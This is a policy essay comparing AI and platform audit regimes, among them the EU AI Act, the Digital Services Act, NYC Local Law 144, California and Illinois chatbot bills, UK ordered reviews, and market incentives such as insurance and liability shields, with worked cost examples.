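Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had powers that no evaluator could obtain by contract. It can demand documents. It can also evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The company may have to provide access to the model and its source code. The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3%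 is $600 million, or 200 times the largest Illinois penalty for a single violation.

Companies have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission's powers are much better suited to investigating a suspected problem than to checking every model each year, so routine checks still depend mainly on evaluators that companies choose.

### Audit laws for children's products

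In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had been preparing rival ballot measures in California, combined them into one. It would have required independent audits of AI products for risks to children, with the results going to the state attorney general. The measure doesn't appear to have reached voters in November.

The state already had a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which took effect that January. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. Early versions also required regular third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a crisis procedure but no audit.

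From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Without an audit, that number could mislead the state. Suppose the example chatbot, which has about 10,000 clear disclosures a week, refers every user whose disclosure its filter catches. If the filter catches 95% of them, the company counts 9,500 referrals a week, and if it catches 80%, the company counts 8,000. An official who saw the number fall could reasonably think that fewer users were in crisis, when the filter had become worse. To tell the difference, someone has to sample the conversations that the filter didn't flag.

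An audit requirement can miss products that children use. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, as introduced, would require both frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish child-protection plans. However, its summary mentions third-party audits only for large frontier developers. The provider of a popular companion app built on another company's model would therefore have to publish a plan, but no auditor would have to check it.

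A better law would base the duty to be audited on how many children use the product and how it behaves, rather than on revenue or computing power. It could require large providers to have an auditor measure missed crisis disclosures, the share of minors in the adult version and the wait for human review. Small providers could use a cheaper outside test, since a $1 million audit would put many of them out of business.

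### New York City's hiring audits

New York City was one of the first places to require audits of an AI product. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses certain software to score job applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and must post a summary online. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, for example, the women's ratio is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the software.

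For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices to applicants. They found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices from 13.

The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does. An employer with no report might not use such software, might have decided that a manager's final say exempts it, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Employers with poor results also had a reason not to publish them, because a published audit could help an applicant sue for discrimination.

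The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The agency relied heavily on complaints, but it had received only two. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. Even a working helpline would probably draw few complaints, because most rejected applicants wouldn't know that software had scored them.

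The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so penalties can add up, but they have little effect if nobody checks for violations.

Lawmakers could avoid much of this by requiring every company that might be covered to file a short statement each year, either naming its auditor or explaining why it is exempt. A regulator could check a sample of the exemptions. Illinois's revenue threshold is much easier to verify than New York's test of how much software assists a manager. There are also so few large frontier developers that a missing audit should be obvious.

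### Platform audits and ordered reviews in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act has produced far more audits than New York's law. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't sell related non-audit services to the platform in the 12 months before or after the audit, and can't audit it for more than ten years in a row. The platform has to publish the report, without confidential details, and explain what it will do about each recommendation. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

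The first reports came out in late 2024. Getting them produced at all was an achievement, helped by a short list of named companies and the threat of large fines, which left platforms little room to claim that the duty didn't apply to them. The quality of the audits is harder to judge. As described earlier, TikTok's auditors didn't consider whether its screen-time tool worked. The law's duties are broad, and an auditor who is unsure what counts as reducing a risk will find it easier to confirm that the company has a procedure than to judge whether it works.

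The same law lets researchers check some of what auditors miss. Since October 2025, a researcher can apply to a national regulator for access to a large platform's internal data. The regulator checks the researcher's independence, purpose and data security, then orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, for instance to protect trade secrets. A separate rule gives researchers access to public data, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

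A similar rule for chatbots would let outsiders compare AI ratings with what happens to real users. Researchers could ask ten chatbot companies for weekly totals of crisis flags among minors and see whether the highly rated products do better. But researchers choose their own questions, so their work can supplement a yearly audit, not replace it.

British regulators can order a review when they suspect a problem. Financial regulators have long been able to require a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert, under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The regulator sets the questions and either appoints the expert or approves the firm's choice, and the firm pays. The Online Safety Act 2023 gives the communications regulator, Ofcom, a similar power over online services, including some chatbots.

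A targeted review ordered by the regulator would suit the one-hour claim well. If parents complained that nobody responded to crises on Sunday mornings, the regulator could have weekend staffing alone reviewed, at a fraction of the cost of a full audit. The company couldn't narrow the questions or choose a lenient expert. However, the regulator needs some sign of trouble before it knows what to ask, and it usually keeps the report confidential, so parents might never learn what the review found.

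| Rule | Who must take part | What the outsider checks | What the public sees | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies that volunteered | Whether safety controls work | No duty to publish | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the company's own framework | Results, under the law's publication rules | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
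| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk; the Code's outside evaluations apply to signatories | The model's systemic risks | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers using certain hiring software | Selection rates by sex and ethnic group | A summary on the employer's website | $500, then $1,500 per violation |
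| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million EU users | Compliance with the Act | The report, without confidential details | 6% of turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act reviews | Services that Ofcom selects | The questions Ofcom sets | Usually nothing | 10% of revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher |

### Incentives that need no mandate

Companies sometimes accept audits because they would lose business otherwise. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies require shops that take cards to meet a common security standard. The largest shops, with more than six million transactions a year for one card brand, need a formal assessment every year. No American federal law imposes this standard, but few shops can afford to refuse cards.

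Purchasers who can insist on a certificate can make audits nearly universal without ensuring that the audits are good. Assessors certified the retailer Target as compliant with the payment card standard in September 2013. Two months later, thieves began stealing the details of about 40 million cards from its systems.

Governments can use their purchasing power in the same way. Cloud companies that want to sell to US federal agencies have generally needed an independent security assessment under the FedRAMP programme. Agencies could set a similar condition for chatbots, including independent tests of how they handle crises. This would affect only companies that want government contracts, so it would not cover, for example, a companion app that sells only to teenagers.

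Business customers can write audit rights into their contracts. The tutoring firms that buy the older version of the example chatbot could require an annual crisis test, notice of any change to the filters, and a refund if the company refuses access. One small firm has little power to demand this, but if the ten largest customers asked for the same test, the company would risk losing all ten by refusing and could satisfy them with one report.

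Insurers have a financial interest in knowing which AI products are dangerous. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. A company that loses this cover will have to buy it separately, and the new insurer can ask for an audit first. AIUC already combines insurance with its AIUC-1 certificate.

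Discounts alone will often be too small to persuade companies to pay for an audit. If the example company pays $500,000 a year for cover, a 20% discount saves it $100,000, which wouldn't pay for a $1 million audit. A company paying $10 million would save $2 million. Small companies are more likely to respond if the insurer requires a cheaper, standard test as a condition of cover.

These incentives work best for products that businesses buy. A teenager downloading a free companion app has no contract to negotiate and doesn't ask for an insurance certificate, so mandates matter most for products like that.

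### Legal protection for audited companies

Lawmakers can also reward audits by making it harder to sue companies that pass them. Ohio did something similar for cybersecurity in 2018, giving companies a defence against data breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably follows a recognised standard. Supporters of the same approach for AI argue that it encourages companies to undergo audits without the burdens of a mandate, and rewards those that take care.

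The objection is that a legal shield has the same value whether the audit is good or bad. Suppose the example company expects to pay $10 million a year in claims. A thorough audit costs $3 million, and fixing the problems it finds would cut claims by 40%. A shallow audit costs $300,000 and would cut them by 2%. In either case, the shield halves the remaining claims.

| | Shallow audit: claims plus fee | Thorough audit: claims plus fee |
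|---|---|---|
| No shield | $10.1 million | $9 million |
| Shield for any audit | $5.2 million | $6 million |
| Shield for thorough audits only | $10.1 million | $6 million |

Without a shield from liability, the thorough audit is cheaper overall because it prevents expensive harm. If any audit earns the shield, the company saves $800,000 by choosing the shallow one, and more people get hurt. These figures are invented, and a company couldn't predict its costs this precisely. But in general, the more a shield reduces what a company pays for harm, the less the company gains from finding and preventing it.

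Limiting the shield to thorough audits restores the incentive, but somebody then has to judge which audits are thorough. That requires inspection and licensing of auditors, which hardly exists yet for AI. People harmed by the product also receive less compensation, $3 million instead of $6 million in the last row of the table.

California's SB 813 avoids most of these problems by letting a court consider an audit without treating it as a complete defence. This gives companies less reason to be audited, but it is safer while nobody reliably checks the quality of audits. A state that wants to offer more protection should at least limit it to what the auditor examined, and remove it if the company withheld evidence. An audit of the example company's main app would then not protect the company from a lawsuit by a family whose child used the older version through a tutoring firm.
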